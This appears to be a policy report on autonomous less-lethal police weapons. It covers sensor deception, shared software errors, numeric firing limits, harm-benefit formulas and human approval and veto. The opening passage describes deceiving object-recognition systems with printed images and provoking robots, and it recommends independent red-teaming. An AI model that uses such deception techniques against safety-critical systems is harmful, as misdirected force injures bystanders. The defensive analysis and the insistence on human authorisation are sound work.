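Some people will try to fool the system. Colledanchise replaced a fire extinguisher with a printed picture of one, and a commercial object-recognition service identified the picture as a real one with 94% confidence. If the system controlled a weapon, a similar deception could make a harmless person appear armed or hide a dangerous one. This kind of deception needs no access to the software, so ordinary computer security won't prevent it.

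Misleading context may also be enough to cause a wrong decision. *SAVeS* (2026) examined how cues that carry meaning steer vision-language models' judgments of what is safe. Its scoring separates models that refuse a dangerous action because of the actual hazard from those that refuse because of a hazard that isn't there. Testers of an armed system could likewise check whether the stated reason for each decision matches something in the scene.

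Others may attack the machine. Colledanchise lists several such cases, including a man in Moscow who hit a robot with a baseball bat and three boys in Osaka who beat one in a shopping mall. If the software treats an attack on the robot as a threat to people, the robot will shock someone for vandalism. Someone could also provoke the robot on purpose to embarrass the police or get a bystander hurt.

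Warning signs in the logs include two sensors that disagree about the same object, a threat that disappears when the camera moves, and a cluster of alerts in one place. A buyer should also pay an independent team to try to deceive the system before it carries a weapon, since the developers will mostly test the tricks they have thought of.

### One error in every machine

Copies of the same software will tend to repeat a mistake wherever the same conditions occur, whereas one officer may correctly judge a scene that another misjudged. Baltimore County installed Omnilert in all 165 of its schools, and the company's technology is in more than 600 schools across the country, according to Matthews.

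The district's spending per pupil implies that it has about 110,000 pupils. If they all passed cameras as often as those in the earlier example, with the same false-alarm rate, a hypothetical automatic trigger would fire by mistake about 3,960 times a year, or 22 times each school day. An update that raised the false-alarm rate tenfold would increase this to 220 a day. Staff at a typical school would then see little more than one false alarm a day and might think the problem was limited to their school.

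Buying from several suppliers would help only partly, because different models can share a weakness. In the study by Guey and colleagues, nine of the 11 models gave the abandoned bag a higher priority in English when the caller described the man as Muslim, although the models came from different companies in several countries.

A fleet of machines is easier to correct than a police force, because one update can fix every machine, while retraining thousands of officers takes years. But an update can also spread a new fault or an attacker's code, and Colledanchise suggests limiting how fast updates go out. A department could install each update on a few unarmed machines first.

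Someone has to review all the logs together, with the software version recorded for each decision, to catch a shared error. They could then see false alarms jump at many sites on the day of an update, or the same object cause alarms in otherwise unrelated schools. If each department keeps its own records, or the supplier treats them as confidential, nobody may notice the error until the injuries are in the news.

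## Writing hard limits on when the system may fire

A hard limit is a measurable condition under which the system cannot fire, regardless of its other calculations. If a person is closer than the minimum range, the weapon stays locked even when the software puts the probability that they are holding a knife at 99%. Limits can therefore reduce the harm from some unfixed errors. A cap of 15 seconds of current would end the repeat-shock loop after three shocks, although the software would still misclassify the man's clenched hand as a refusal.

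The limits should run in a separate program that can prevent the system from firing but can't make it fire. This program should have its own sensors where possible. If it shares a camera with the targeting software, and that camera places the person two metres too far away, both will use the wrong distance.

### Turning police warnings into numbers

Police forces already have lists of the main dangers. LAPD's *Electronic Control Device TASER 7* (2025) tells officers to avoid shocking people who are on an elevated surface, in water that restricts their movement, near flammable vapour, under 12, visibly frail or already handcuffed. But this applies only "when practicable", and officers may depart from the guidance if they can justify it afterwards. Rules for a machine must specify how high counts as elevated and what the machine should do if it can't determine whether someone is elevated.

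Heyns asked for more specific standards in 2014, including for a projectile's accuracy and energy, the amount of electricity and the dose of irritant. For a machine, each limit needs a number, a sensor to check it and an allowance for error:

| Limit | Source of the number | How the system checks it | Error to allow for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum range | Impact energy at each distance, measured for that round | Laser rangefinder | Rangefinder error, and how far the person can move before impact |
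| Forbidden body zones | Injury records, which point to the head and neck above all | Camera estimate of the body's position | Combined error of weapon, camera and movement |
| Total exposure | The longest shock that researchers have studied well | Pulse counter for each person | Swapped identities, and shocks from other weapons |
| Enclosed spaces | No agreed safe dose of gas, so a ban indoors and in vehicles | Building map and depth camera | Outdated maps, and open windows nearby |
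| Height or water | The drop from which a stiff fall would probably do serious harm; any water that could cover a face | Depth map of the ground around the person | Glass, dark water, and edges hidden behind the person |
| Bystanders | The highest acceptable chance of hitting someone else | Detection of people beside and behind the target | Hidden people, and people who step into the way |
| Apparent children | An age set in policy | Estimated age or height | Error in the age estimate |
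| Uncertain sensors | The largest error that the other limits allow for | Self-tests and comparison between sensors | Mistakes that the sensors share |

The allowance for error can be large. Suppose a round has a minimum range of 10 metres, and the rangefinder's random error has a standard deviation (its typical size) of 0.3 metres. A person running towards the weapon at 5 metres a second would cover 2 metres in the 0.4 seconds between measurement and impact. Allowing for three standard deviations adds another 0.9 metres, so the weapon should stay locked when the rangefinder reads less than 12.9 metres.

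Existing minimum ranges may not reflect a consistent level of harm. The older Swiss launcher's 20-metre minimum apparently settled a political argument after several severe eye injuries in the 1980s. A newer launcher's rubber pellets have a minimum of 5 metres, where Fierz lists their energy as about 4.5 joules per square centimetre, compared with 3.9 for the older launcher's prisms at 20 metres. A machine that obeyed both rules and fired each weapon at its minimum range would hit people harder with the newer one.

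Tasers need a minimum range for a different reason, since probes that land too close together mainly cause pain. Axon's *TASER 10 User Manual* (2026) recommends a gap of at least 30 cm. The older Taser 7's long-range cartridge, which LAPD approves for use from 12 feet, fires two probes that spread at 3.5 degrees. At 12 feet the probes would be only about 22 cm apart, ignoring the small gap between them at launch, and they would not reach 30 cm until about 16 feet. Software that followed the approved range exactly would sometimes hurt people without stopping them.

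The usual limit on total exposure is 15 seconds. A model policy by the Stanford Center for Racial Justice allows at most three five-second cycles, and TASER International (2013), now Axon, cited human studies of up to 15 seconds of current from one weapon. The limit therefore mostly reflects the range of exposures that researchers have tested. Nobody has shown that 15 seconds separates safe exposures from dangerous ones, for either sick or healthy people.

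Seconds are also an imprecise measure of dose. According to Axon, a Taser 10 delivers 22 pulses per second through two connected probes and 44 through three or more, so a 15-second discharge could deliver 330 pulses or 660. British officials had worried that extra probes might also make each pulse too strong, but tests by the government laboratory Dstl confirmed that only two probes contribute to any single pulse. A limit of 330 pulses would be stricter than a limit of 15 seconds, and a machine can count pulses as easily as seconds.

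Age is much harder to measure. Suppose the limit protects anyone under 12, and the software's age estimates have a standard deviation of four years. To protect at least about 97.5% of children who are almost 12, the system would have to refuse to fire at anyone it estimated to be under 20. This would also protect many young adults, some of them violent. Height is easier to measure, but a height limit would treat a tall 11-year-old as an adult.

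Some limits reduce a danger without removing it. A ban on shocking people beside a drop would not have saved Stanley Downen, the 77-year-old who died after hitting his head on level pavement. If tear gas is banned only indoors, gas fired in the street can still enter a home through an open window. The rule about uncertain sensors has a similar gap, because software can assign high confidence to a mistaken detection. Omnilert's detector reportedly gave a 90% probability of a firearm when Taki Allen was eating crisps.

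### How hard a round hits

A 30-gram round travelling at 100 metres per second has a kinetic energy of

½ × 0.03 × 100² = 150 joules.

Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so if a batch of rounds flies 10% too fast, each round carries 21% more energy, for a total of about 182 joules. A round fired at normal speed from a drone flying toward the person at 60 miles an hour would reach them at nearly 127 metres per second and carry 241 joules, ignoring air resistance. A limit based on tests with a stationary launcher would not account for the added energy, so the system has to include its own speed in the calculation.

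Buyers should also check whether the mass on a data sheet includes the cartridge case. Fierz lists a Swiss single round at 77 grams with a muzzle speed of 85 metres per second, which would give 278 joules. But the energy listed at its 5-metre minimum range is only 100 to 110 joules, which implies a projectile of about 30 grams, so the 77 grams presumably includes the case.

A round's energy per area depends on the width of its nose. The 150-joule round delivers about 12 joules per square centimetre with a nose 40 mm across and about 48 with a nose 20 mm across, so the narrower round is much more likely to break the skin. A soft nose that flattens on impact lowers the energy per area, so testers should measure the round on impact as well as in flight.

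Neither figure shows what the round will do to a particular person. A blow that bruises a thigh can fracture a skull, and no impact energy is known to be safe for an eye. Amnesty International's *Kinetic Impact Projectiles in Law Enforcement* (2023) adds that slim people are more likely to suffer damage to organs and bones, and that people on blood-thinning medication can bleed dangerously. An energy limit that is reasonable for the legs must therefore be combined with a ban on hitting the head, which works only if the shots are accurate.

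### How often a shot goes too high

Suppose a launcher aims at a man's lower abdomen and his head begins 45 cm above the aim point. If vertical errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 cm, a shot has to go three standard deviations too high to reach the height of his head, and about 0.1% of shots do. If the standard deviation is 30 cm, the head is one and a half standard deviations away, and about 7% of shots go that high. That is about 50 times as many, although some of them would pass over or beside the head.

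A buyer can also work backwards from an acceptable risk. To keep high shots below 1 in 1,000, the aim point must be about 3.1 standard deviations below the head, which is 46 cm in the first case and 93 cm in the second. The second weapon could aim no higher than just above an average man's knees, and it should not fire at him at all if he is sitting down.

The same calculation works for bystanders. If a woman's body begins 60 cm to the right of the aim point and the sideways error is 30 cm, about 2.3% of shots will go at least that far to the right. The system must also check what is behind the man, because a shot that misses his leg keeps going. Amnesty International warns that bouncing rounds off the ground, which some police do deliberately, increases the risk of hitting faces. Software can prevent deliberate bouncing by rejecting any aim point on the ground.

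### Testing real accuracy

PA Consulting's *Taser 10 Technical Testing Results*, produced for the British Home Office, covers about 1,080 shots, mostly fired between September and December 2024. For the main accuracy tests, specialists clamped the weapon in a rig and measured how far each probe landed from the laser sight's dot. They focused mainly on 10.1 metres, the range at which the probe should hit the dot.

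At that range, probes from the most-tested magazine landed 8.7 cm too low on average, with a vertical standard deviation of 4.7 cm. This bias makes a hit to the head less likely, but a probe aimed at the lower torso could land in the groin, which Axon advises users to avoid. Software could aim higher to compensate, but the average miss varied from 6.0 to 9.2 cm across four handles, so engineers would have to calibrate each weapon separately.

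The 10-centimetre circle that UN Human Rights sets for impact projectiles is a useful comparison, although the Taser 10 doesn't fire them. Most of these probes would have landed outside the circle. Judging by their spread, only about half would land inside it even if the bias were perfectly corrected.

The testers excluded one shot at 10.1 metres because its wire broke and the probe probably tumbled in flight. Excluding it was sensible for measuring how a working weapon behaves, but a limit meant to keep high shots below 1 in 1,000 has to allow for a fault that appeared once in about 100 shots.

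A rig firing at a flat target also leaves out most of the error in a real encounter. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the ammunition contributes 2 cm, the camera's estimate of the body's position 5 cm, and the person's movement 14 cm. The total is √(2² + 5² + 14²), or 15 cm. Halving the ammunition's error would reduce the total only to 14.9 cm, while halving the error from movement would reduce it to 8.8 cm.

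People can also move much further than 14 cm. A Taser 10 probe takes about a sixth of a second to travel 10 metres. If the system takes another fifth of a second to process the image and fire, a man whose legs give way could drop more than 60 cm before the probe arrives, putting his head where his abdomen was. Such movements don't follow a bell curve, so testers need moving dummies that duck, stumble and fall.

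Heyns recommended testing the weapon, ammunition, sight and guidelines together under real conditions, such as in the dark or with the user in riot gear. For a drone, those conditions would include wind, hard turns and collisions. When British testers dropped the Taser 10 onto a hard surface, the laser sight sometimes shifted and a weapon set to "safe" sometimes became armed, though none fired. PA Consulting advises withdrawing any handle that has been severely dropped. A drone that hits a wall should therefore lock its weapon until someone has checked it.

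### The Taser's five-second limit

A Taser X2 without automatic shutdown can shock someone for longer than its built-in five-second limit. If the officer keeps holding the trigger, the shock continues until they let go or the battery runs out, according to the San Diego County Sheriff (2017). Axon sold equipment for the X2 that ends the cycle at five seconds even if the officer is still holding the trigger. The City of Alexandria, Virginia, requires a power pack with this feature on every Taser it issues.

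On the Taser 10, each police department chooses how the shutdown works. With the strictest setting, Hard Stop, an officer must release the trigger and press a switch to continue. The other settings let the officer extend the shock by holding the switch or, if the department has disabled the shutdown, the trigger. Hard Stop prevents a clenched finger from causing a long shock, but an officer can still deliberately give a series of shocks.

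Extra probes can also prolong the shock. The current starts after the second probe, and Axon states that every further probe adds five seconds. Firing all ten probes in quick succession would therefore produce 45 seconds of current. If an officer hit three people with two probes each, the first person could receive 25 seconds, 20 of them because of shots at other people. Thick clothing makes extra shots more likely, since only 88% of probes got through the heaviest clothing in the British tests. If each probe's chance is independent, both probes in a pair would get through about 77% of the time.

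An automated system therefore needs a limit on the total current each person receives, as well as a limit on each cycle. It must keep each person's running total when it changes weapons or briefly loses sight of them.

The Taser 10 also logs each shot and when the user raises or lowers the weapon. After a reportable use of force, LAPD supervisors must attach this data to the report. But if an officer loads live cartridges into a purple training magazine, the weapon works normally and logs the shots as training. An auditor should compare the log with the number of cartridges used.

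Automatic shutdown changed what happens when an officer holds the trigger down. Its effect on injuries is unknown because most injury studies don't name the Taser model, let alone its settings.

### How much misuse limits could block

The police watchdog for England and Wales, IOPC (2021), reviewed 101 of its investigations involving Tasers between 2015 and 2020. Officers had discharged a Taser at 94 people, and just under a third of them received prolonged shocks. In eight incidents, the shock was continuous for more than 20 seconds. The longest lasted 67 seconds, according to The Independent. Fourteen cases involved a potentially unsafe place or circumstance.

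Limits on duration and surroundings could therefore have affected between 30 and 45 of the cases, depending on how much the two groups overlap. This estimate is generous because stopping each shock after five seconds would have shortened many of them without preventing them, some of the long shocks may have been justified, and a sensor might not have recognised every unsafe place.

The limits would have helped much less with the other problems. The IOPC found possible misuse of Tasers to make people comply in almost a quarter of the cases, and missed chances to calm the situation in just under a third. An officer can stay within the limits, firing from a permitted distance, on level ground and for less than five seconds, and still be shocking a man for refusing an order. The cases reviewed were the most serious and sensitive ones, so the proportions don't apply to ordinary Taser use.

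The American protest data put a similar upper bound on what hard limits could prevent. Of the 412 incidents, 264 (64%) were prohibited uses. Hard limits could have blocked some of these, but not the ones that were wrong only because the person was a journalist or a medic.

### Fitting the limits to weapons that officers fire

None of these limits requires an autonomous system. A launcher could be designed not to fire below its minimum range while leaving every other decision to the officer holding it, much as a Taser's automatic shutdown already does. This would prevent many of the same errors and keep someone on the scene who can ask questions, notice that a man is ill or decide to wait.

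An autonomous system may cause fewer head injuries than officers with ordinary launchers simply because it has a range limit. For a fair comparison, a supplier has to prove that its system does better than officers whose launchers have the same limit. A trial should therefore include a group of shifts in which officers carry these launchers, which would also be cheaper than an autonomous system and easier to abandon if they worked badly.

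Officers reasonably object that a rangefinder adds weight and can fail in rain, and that a weapon that won't fire could get an officer killed. Officers might also take an unlocked trigger as permission to fire. Heyns saw a similar danger in the label "less lethal", which could lead officers to stop asking whether they are using too much force.

Training and careful design could reduce this last problem. The weapon could show a warning when a limit blocks it and nothing otherwise, so it never displays a green light. It could also log each blocked attempt. If one officer tries to fire from too close six times in a month, supervisors can step in before anyone is seriously injured.

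### Why passing every limit doesn't justify force

A shot can pass every limit in the table and still be unjustified, because under LAPD rules verbal threats alone don't justify a weapon of this kind. For example, a man sitting on the grass in a park might shout that he will beat up the next officer who comes near him. If he is an adult, 14 metres away on level ground, with nobody behind him and all the sensors working, a launcher aimed at his shins would pass every limit. But if his hands are empty and he hasn't moved, he has made only a verbal threat.

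The limits describe how a shot would land, but the man's case depends on whether anyone needs to shoot. Amnesty International argues that impact projectiles are justified only to prevent severe injury to another person, because a more harmful weapon requires a greater danger to justify its use. Range and energy readings can't show that such a danger exists. If a developer treats the limits as the only test, the system will fire at people simply because it can hit them in the legs.

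### When a limit could cost a life

Suppose a man on a first-floor balcony is strangling a woman. The height limit locks the Taser because he might fall, and the bystander limit locks it because she is so close to him. If the police outside also have a rifle, they might shoot him because the Taser is locked. If they don't, she may die while the Taser stays locked.

The written policies allow exceptions for such cases. LAPD's "when practicable" lets an officer take the risk, and the Stanford Center for Racial Justice would allow force against a child or an elderly person who poses an imminent threat of serious injury. A developer could add the same exception to the software, but the system would then have to judge whether someone's life was in danger. If it could do that reliably, it would need far fewer limits. An exception therefore makes sense only if a person can lift the limit in time.

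Some limits shouldn't have an exception even when a life is at stake. If the sensors can't tell an attacker from the woman he is attacking, unlocking the weapon may mean shocking her. The height limit is different because it protects the attacker from a known danger, and saving the woman's life could justify exposing him to it.

Limits can also block justified shots. If each of the eight limits blocked 5% of justified shots, independently of the others, only 66% would get through. Amnesty International wants police who plan to introduce any new weapon to first review past situations in which they might have used it. A department could test the proposed limits on the same cases and examine every justified shot they would have blocked, starting with those in which someone was about to be killed.

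## Testing whether force would be necessary and proportionate

Hard limits control how a shot lands. If software is also to decide whether anyone should shoot, a developer has to turn necessity and proportionality into something a computer can work out. The simplest attempt compares the harm that force would prevent with the harm it would cause:

fire if *p* × *e* × *H* > *h*

Here *p* is the chance that the person will attack, *e* is the chance that the weapon would stop the attack, *H* is the harm the attack would do, and *h* is the average harm the weapon does to the person it hits.

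Suppose an attack does 100 units of harm, the weapon works 65% of the time, and a shock does 3 units of harm on average. Shocking a real attacker then prevents an average of 65 units, so the formula favours firing whenever *p*, the probability that the person is a real attacker, is above 3 ÷ 65, or about 4.6%.

At that threshold, about 21 of every 22 people the system shocked would have been harmless. At this ratio, the harm and benefit roughly balance, since 22 shocks do 66 units of harm and a 65% chance of stopping the one attacker is worth 65.

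A less harmful or more reliable weapon makes the result worse because it lowers the threshold. If a new model did only 1 unit of harm, the threshold would fall to 1.5%, and about 64 of every 65 people shocked at that threshold would have been harmless.

### Why the law looks at individual conduct

In Bryan's case, the Ninth Circuit wanted objective facts showing that he was an immediate threat. A score of 4.6% isn't such a fact, because it mostly describes other people who looked or moved like him. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) cites a similar principle from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, that police must make every effort to tell violent people from peaceful protesters and must not blame the peaceful ones for what others do.

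Ethical accounts of self-defence often start from the idea that an attacker loses some protection from harm by attacking. The 21 harmless people have done nothing to lose theirs, but the formula does not account for this difference. If shocking an attacker's brother would make the attacker give up 65% of the time, the formula would rate the brother as an equally good target.

Officers also act on probabilities, and any workable rule will sometimes lead them to shock someone harmless. A developer could therefore keep the formula and raise the threshold. Counting harm to the person about 11 times as heavily as harm to the victim would raise the threshold from 4.6% to 50%. But no measurement supports a weight of 11, and somebody would have chosen it because 4.6% looked too low. The score could also still depend on the person's clothes instead of their conduct.

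### What necessity adds

The formula compares firing with doing nothing, while necessity requires a comparison with gentler options. If *a* is the chance that stepping back and talking would prevent the attack, and talking does no harm, the test becomes:

fire if *p* × (*e* − *a*) × *H* > *h*

If talking works 60% of the time, the weapon adds only five percentage points, and the threshold rises from 4.6% to 60%. If talking works at least as often as the weapon, the system never fires.

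This version is much better, but *a* is hard to estimate for one person in one room. The police can also talk first while keeping the weapon ready, which may work better than either option alone. What the police do can also change *p*.

*When Tasers Fail* (Gilbert, Caputo and Hing, 2019) describes a fatal police shooting in Burlington, Vermont. In 2016 Phil Grenon, a 76-year-old with a mental illness, came to the door of his flat with a knife in each hand. An officer fired a Taser as Grenon slammed the door, and it had no effect. Grenon was now alone and could hurt only himself. The officers tied the door shut, phoned him more than a dozen times and waited almost four hours before going in. They found him standing silently in the shower, still holding the knives. They tried pepper balls, which made the officers cough more than Grenon, and then a Taser. When the Taser failed again, police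 shot and killed him.

While the officers were in the corridor and the door was tied shut, the chance that Grenon would attack someone was close to zero. It was much higher when they were at the bathroom door, because they were within his reach. They had a reason to go in, since they didn't know whether he was still alive. But software that reran the formula at each step would treat the danger created by its own approach as a reason to fire.

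### Why passive resistance needs a separate rule

The formula also gives the wrong answer for the woman who sits in a government office and refuses to leave. Here *p* is the chance that she stays unless someone moves her, which is 100%. If her protest causes other visitors 10 units of harm in total, and pepper spray would end it 65% of the time, spraying her prevents 6.5 units and causes perhaps 3. Spraying her is therefore justified under the formula, and more so with each additional visitor in the queue, but the UN rule prohibits such force however many people are waiting.

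Under a similar LAPD rule, officers should not use a Taser on someone who seems unarmed and is only resisting passively or disobeying. They may use one against an immediate threat, or when there is "an articulable risk" that the incident could otherwise escalate to deadly force. Software could treat a 4.6% probability as such a risk, but an officer has to explain the risk in words and defend that explanation later, which is difficult if the person was only sitting down.

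LAPD applies the same two conditions to an armed person who is threatening suicide, and the immediate threat must be to someone else. A developer who counted the person's death among the harms that force could prevent might get a different answer.

### How often Tasers fail

Police records suggest that 65% is a realistic value for *e*. Gilbert and colleagues obtained usable data on more than 30,000 Taser uses from 12 large American cities. Officers rated the Taser effective 54.7% of the time in Indianapolis and 79.5% in El Paso, and the rate was below 70% in seven of the 12 cities. Axon's chief executive had claimed 80 to 95% in 2015.

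Los Angeles and New York measure Taser success differently. Los Angeles counts every trigger pull, while New York counts each officer's Taser once. If an officer shocks a man three times and only the third shock works, the success rate for that encounter is 33% by the Los Angeles method and 100% by the New York method. This difference may explain much of the gap between the overall rates in Los Angeles (57.1%) and New York (77.4%). The Los Angeles method suits the formula better because an autonomous system has to justify each shock separately.

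Axon objects that the records may leave out people who gave up when they saw the weapon. Gilbert and colleagues report that most of the cities' data did cover only firings. But the objection matters less here, because if people surrender at the sight of a Taser, that is a reason to display one before firing.

These figures are for older models, and figures for newer ones are scarce. Global News' *Kingston police use of force incidents decline in 2025 year end report* lists nine Taser deployments in the Canadian city in 2025, six of which worked. With so few deployments, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

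A single average is also misleading for any one shot, because the result depends heavily on where the darts land and what the person is wearing. If a heavy coat cut *e* to 30%, the threshold would rise to 10%. The system would then need less evidence to shock someone in a T-shirt than to shock someone in a coat.

### What happens after a failure

The formula assumes that a failed shock changes nothing, but the shock may make a person more violent. *Tased, then shot* (Caputo, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019) drew on nearly 3,000 shootings and found 258 people whom American police shot dead after a Taser failed in 2015 to 2017. They made up about one in 12 fatal police shootings (WCBE, 2019). In 106 of these cases, Gilbert and colleagues found that the person became more violent after the shock, and they say the Taser may have escalated the situation. Some of these people may have been about to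 attack anyway.

A rough calculation suggests that counting the 258 deaths could nearly double the average harm of a shock. They average 86 a year. Gilbert and colleagues say only that police shock tens of thousands of Americans annually, but if the number is 30,000, about one shock in 350 is followed by a failure and a fatal shooting. Counting each death as 1,000 units would then add 2.9 units to the average harm of a shock and raise the threshold to 9%.

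This estimate is too high if police would have shot many of the same people without trying a Taser first. It also undercounts harm by leaving out people who survived their gunshot wounds and officers hurt after a Taser failed. The figure would differ for a drone with no armed officer nearby, since a failed shot would leave the attacker free to continue.

### The US military's "risk of significant injury"

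A developer also needs a value for *h*. The closest thing to an official one is a US military measure called the risk of significant injury. The Department of Defense's *Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW) Human Effects Characterization* (2012) defines it as a weapon's potential to directly cause death, permanent injury, or any injury that needs more than first aid from oneself or a comrade. Such first aid is the lowest of three levels of care. The next is resuscitation, stabilisation and emergency care, and the highest includes surgery.

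This helps commanders compare weapons, but it can't provide a value for *h*, because it gives a death the same weight as an injury that heals in a month. Suppose a weapon with a 1% risk hits 1,000 people and significantly injures ten. If all ten die, at 1,000 units each, the average harm is 10 units per person hit and the formula's threshold is 15%. If all ten break a wrist instead, at 20 units each, the average is 0.2 units and the threshold is 0.3%.

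The measure also leaves out pain, fear and every injury that needs only basic first aid. It is unclear whether "directly" covers a skull fractured in a fall after a shock. Rush (2018) explains in *Risk of Significant Injury Parameters for Non-Lethal Weapons Solutions* that the figure describes a group, not an individual, and assumes that people use the weapon as intended. The figure therefore can't show whether this man is too frail for a shock, and it leaves out injuries from misuse.

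Rush describes the measure as the probability of permanent injury, which is narrower than the official definition, so a buyer should ask which definition a supplier used. The Department of Defense also grades how much researchers know about a weapon's effects, from level 1 (theory) to level 9 (validated by use in the field), but requires no minimum level. A low risk estimate at level 3 is much weaker evidence than the same estimate at level 9.

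### Proportionality scores that police already use

Some police departments already score their uses of force afterward. *Police Force Analysis System Tenth Summary Report* (Scales, 2026) applies two scores to incidents in San Jose, California. One rates the justification for force from 0 to 20, using the *Graham* factors of crime, threat, resistance and flight. The other compares the level of force with the level of resistance, on a scale from −6 to +6. In 2025, 11% of the city's 598 incidents scored below 6 for justification, and 7% scored +3 or more for force. Scales notes that a high force score means the incident carries more risk for the department, but doesn't mean the force was excessive.

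This is a sensible way to choose cases for review, but it would be a poor rule for deciding when to fire. The scores come from police reports, so officers have already judged who was a threat and who was resisting. If the justification score is a simple sum of its four parts, the crime contributed 4.0 points to the 2025 average of 13.5 and the threat only 2.1, although the Ninth Circuit treats immediate threat as the most important factor. A shoplifter who runs and struggles could get a fairly high score without endangering anyone. Neither score measures whether waiting would have worked.

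### Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor"

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed using rules to stop a robot's attacks before they happen. His "ethical governor" sits between the robot's control software and its weapon. It is one of four designs in his 2009 book, according to Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

The governor first checks each proposed attack against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the military's orders, and blocks any attack they forbid. An attack that passes still needs a positive instruction derived from a human commander, as Arkin explains in a chapter published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017). The governor then looks for a weapon and a release point that would do less harm to civilians.

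In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor software blocked the attack because its rules protected cemeteries. In another, the software chose a release point that spared a hospital and a block of flats but might have killed people in a taxi. The rules permitted this because a table allowed limited civilian harm for a target of that importance. The researchers had invented the table's values for the demonstration, so they had made the proportionality judgment themselves before anyone knew there would be a taxi.

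Arkin's main argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* is that robots could behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, he says, so it can hold its fire when the situation is unclear. It also needn't act from fear or anger, or ignore unexpected evidence as people under stress often do. He cites a survey of American troops in Iraq in which about 10% reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this.

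The survey is good evidence that soldiers behave badly, but it can't show that robots would do better. Prior assumptions can also bias software's classifications, as may have happened with the clarinet in Florida. Arkin himself lists telling fighters from civilians among the unsolved problems. In his later chapter, he says that ethical rules are abstract and often conflict. He judged in 2017 that battlefield use was probably a decade or two away.

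### Human Rights Watch on judgment, communication and dignity

Human Rights Watch accepts that autonomous weapons would not act from fear or anger, but argues that they would also lack the natural reluctance to hurt people that holds many officers back.

Deciding whether force is necessary and proportionate first requires judging what someone intends. Officers do this using tone of voice, facial expressions and their own experience of being human, and Human Rights Watch doubts that software could do it as well as they can. People may also react differently to a machine than to an officer, and its software could misclassify their fear as a threat.

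The second objection is that officers can calm someone by appealing to their reason, emotions and interests, and force is a last resort only if somebody has seriously tried this.

The dignity objection would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. On this view, a machine that kills treats a person as a set of data points and can't understand what a life is worth. Human Rights Watch therefore wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, in policing as well as war.

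Arkin's best reply to these objections is that they compare machines with officers at their best. The officers who shocked Bryan and Armstrong could read the men's faces and talk to them, and still used excessive force. Some of the objections are also predictions about technology. In April 2025, Human Rights Watch saw little prospect of a weapon that could defuse a standoff as a person could. That objection is weaker than it was, because language models can already hold a long, patient conversation, but it is unclear whether a frightened man would put down a knife because a voice from the weapon asked him to.

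Human Rights Watch has a strong reply too. A remote operator is also out of danger, so a police force can reduce fear without handing the decision to software. Better software also wouldn't answer the dignity objection. That objection is strongest for killing, the subject of most of the group's argument, and it is less obvious that a five-second shock violates someone's dignity. Many people accept automatic speeding fines, which a court can cancel, but a shock can't be undone. Each of the 21 harmless people could reasonably complain that no person had considered their case before they were hurt.

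### Which claims could be tested

Researchers could test several of these claims without firing at anyone:

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| A machine holds its fire longer when it is unsure | Give officers and the software the same staged encounters, many with harmless people, and compare wrongful decisions to fire |
| Software misreads tone and expression | Have actors repeat the same movements while angry, frightened or joking |
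| People react differently to a machine | Randomly assign volunteers to take orders from an officer or an unarmed drone |
| A machine can't talk someone down | Have trained actors play people in crisis, with an officer or the software speaking to them |
| A score of 5% means a 5% chance of attack | Run the software silently and count how many people with that score attack |
| Machine force violates dignity | No experiment can settle this, though a survey could show how many people agree |

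Testing the score requires a large sample. If 500 people each had a true 5% chance of attacking, about 25 would attack, but anything from 15 to 35 would be unsurprising. Officers would also prevent some attacks, which would make the score look too high. Even an accurate score can't show whether a 5% chance of attack justifies a shock.

Proportionality is harder to test because it is a judgment, and there is no independent answer to check it against. A panel of judges and police trainers could review the software's decisions, but this would measure only how often the panel agrees with them.

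### What a machine may screen and what a person must decide

The formula is still useful for ruling force out, although meeting its threshold doesn't justify a shot. If a man is standing on the edge of a roof, a shock might do 60 units of harm on average, and the threshold rises to 92%. Nobody should fire when force fails even this generous test.

The specification should therefore allow software to block force for reasons of necessity or proportionality, but never to authorise it. The software may block force when:

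- the person appears unarmed and is sitting, lying or standing still;
- nobody is within the person's reach, and nobody has yet warned them or given them time to respond;
- a cautious estimate of the harm from force exceeds the harm it would prevent;
- the measured threat has ended, for example because the knife is on the floor.

A person must decide whether the targeted individual's conduct shows an immediate danger, whether gentler options remain, and whether the aim is worth the expected harm. The person deciding has to see and hear enough of the encounter to name the conduct that justified force, and citing a software score such as 87% isn't enough. The software shouldn't treat silence as approval, so the weapon doesn't fire if nobody answers.

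Under this rule, some attacks will succeed while the system waits. In the original example, holding fire at the threshold would let about one person in 22 attack, and the weapon would have stopped that attack roughly two times in three. Holding fire would also spare the other 21 people a shock.

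## Designing human approval, veto and stop

If software may block force but never authorise it, a person must consent before the weapon fires, and must have enough time and information to refuse. Designers can give people three kinds of control. With approval, the weapon does not fire until someone consents. With a veto, it fires at the end of a countdown unless someone objects. With a stop, a person can end force that has already begun. Military writers call approval "in the loop" control and the other two "on the loop", as the Centre for Military Ethics does in *Principles into Practice*.

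| Control | If the person does nothing | What the person must judge | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The weapon doesn't fire | Whether this individual's conduct justifies force | As long as the person takes |
| Veto | The weapon fires | The same | The length of the countdown |
| Stop | The force continues | Whether the need has ended or something has gone wrong | Until the harm is done |

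Stopping force is quicker than approving or vetoing it because the person only has to notice a change. Police1 quotes researchers who used 0.56 seconds as an example of how long an officer might take to react to a signal to stop shooting. If a remote operator were as fast and the video link added 0.15 seconds each way, the stop would take 0.86 seconds, and a Taser 10 with two connected probes would deliver about 19 more pulses in that time. Noticing that a hand has opened probably takes longer than reacting to a signal. A stop can't recall a foam round or prevent a fall, so it can't replace approval.

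### How long a person needs

Suppose an operator has three seconds to veto a shot. The system takes 0.5 seconds to show the scene, the operator takes 2 seconds to understand it and 1 second to decide, and the command takes 0.3 seconds to reach the weapon. The total is 3.8 seconds, so the veto arrives 0.8 seconds too late to stop the shot.

Those figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the whole sequence for a less-lethal weapon. The closest measurements come from self-driving cars, whose software sometimes asks a person far away for help:

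| Step | Invented figure | Measurements from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Show the scene | 0.5 s | 0.1 to 0.3 s on average, 0.5 s at worst |
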